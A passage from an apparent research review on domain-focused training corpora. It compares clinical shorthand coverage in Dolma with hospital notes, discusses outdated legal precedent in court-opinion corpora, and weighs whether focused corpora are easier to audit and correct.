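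In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) measured the difference in vocabulary. They took 100 shorthand terms from the discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database, and estimated how many documents in an earlier version of Dolma used each term in its medical sense.

| Shorthand | Meaning | Uses in the hospital notes | Estimated documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
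| EOMI | Extraocular movements intact | 179,351 | 875 |
| ppx | Prophylaxis | 20,231 | 594 |
| AVSS | Afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
| HKS | Heel-knee-shin test | 6,457 | 1 |
| GBM | Glioblastoma | 1,824 | 204,479 |

Glioblastoma, a brain cancer, is often discussed in research and the news, but articles rarely mention that a patient's eyes move normally. Across all 100 terms, the correlation between the two counts was only 0.15, which was not statistically significant.

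The researchers then asked models to explain each term. Me-LLaMA 13B, whose training included MIMIC notes, got 84% right, compared with 61% for its Llama 2 base. Its gain would probably be smaller on another hospital's notes, because its training notes and the test terms came from the same hospital, and shorthand may differ elsewhere. Meditron 70B, trained on medical papers and guidelines, scored 81%, against 73% for its base. OpenBioLLM 70B, built on the stronger Llama 3, scored 80%, slightly below its base's 83%. The general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96%, so a developer doesn't always need a medical model to read notes.

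In Dolma, patient forums supplied 61% of the sampled documents that used the shorthand "Abx" for antibiotics, and medical dictionaries and encyclopaedias supplied 47% of those that used "EOMI". Research papers supplied only a third of the documents for the typical term. A developer who kept only journals would therefore remove many of the pages that explain doctors' shorthand.

### Past decisions in a legal corpus

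Court opinions also reflect the law of a particular time and place. American courts treated abortion as a constitutional right under *Roe v. Wade* from 1973 until 2022, when the Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The 3.4 million American decisions that Zheng, Guha and colleagues used to pretrain their legal encoder in 2021 all predate the change. Even a current corpus would contain nearly fifty years of opinions under the old rule and only a few years under the new one.

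The statistics of this text could bias a model trained to predict it towards the old rule. Every opinion was correct when the judge wrote it, so a filter for accuracy or quality would keep them all. The developer could instead mark each opinion with its date and status, or retrieve the current law when a user asks. Neither step would make American decisions a reliable guide to abortion law in Ireland or Brazil. Opinions also cover only disputes that reached a judge, so a corpus of them contains little about the many that the parties settled privately.

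### Are focused corpora easier to audit and correct?

Advocates of focused corpora argue that developers can check them more easily because they are smaller and their sources are known. The argument about sources is well supported. A journal article has a date, named authors and usually a permanent identifier, so software can look up whether the journal has retracted it. Maslenkova and colleagues listed every source in HC4 with its token count, so readers can see that the corpus contains few guidelines.

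Jia and colleagues provide evidence that the type of source affects how many false medical claims a corpus contains. They searched Dolma for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims and used GPT-4o to classify a sample of the documents they found. Of the documents that took a position on a given claim, 31% supported the claim that vaccines cause autism and 66% supported magnet therapy as a treatment for arthritis. The supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from research papers. Leaving out commercial health sites and personal blogs should therefore remove many false claims, although it would also remove some useful text.

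Size is a weak reason to expect focused corpora to be easier to audit than broad ones. PubMedBERT's corpus has 3.2 billion words, which is small by current standards, but a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 107 years to finish it. Auditors of focused corpora therefore depend on software and samples, as auditors of broad corpora do. Jia and colleagues searched terabytes of web text with a public tool, and Chen and colleagues counted mentions of diseases and groups in the Pile on a single computer.

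Outsiders may find a focused corpus harder to audit than an open web corpus, even if it is smaller, because they may not have access to the text. Anyone can search Dolma, whereas privacy rules restrict access to hospital notes, and publishers keep their archives private. Maslenkova and colleagues could release only part of HC4, because some licences that allow commercial use forbid redistribution.

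Knowing the sources also does not reveal how a model trained on them will behave. Maslenkova and colleagues chose every source in HC4 but discovered the differences in prescribing only by training and testing models. They describe the patterns as often unpredictable.

Correcting a small corpus is more practical because retraining the model takes less computing. PubMedBERT's training took about five days on one machine with 16 graphics processors. None of these studies removed a bias from a focused corpus, retrained the model and measured an improvement. Zhang and colleagues instead tried to correct the model by training it to prevent a second network from detecting the patient's sex. The number of tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a gap in false alarms stayed at 20. A new classifier could still recover information about patients'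 sex.

Correcting existing text cannot fill every gap in a corpus. A developer can remove a retracted trial or give more weight to notes about women, but if few women took part in trials of a heart drug, the missing results will not exist until someone runs new trials.
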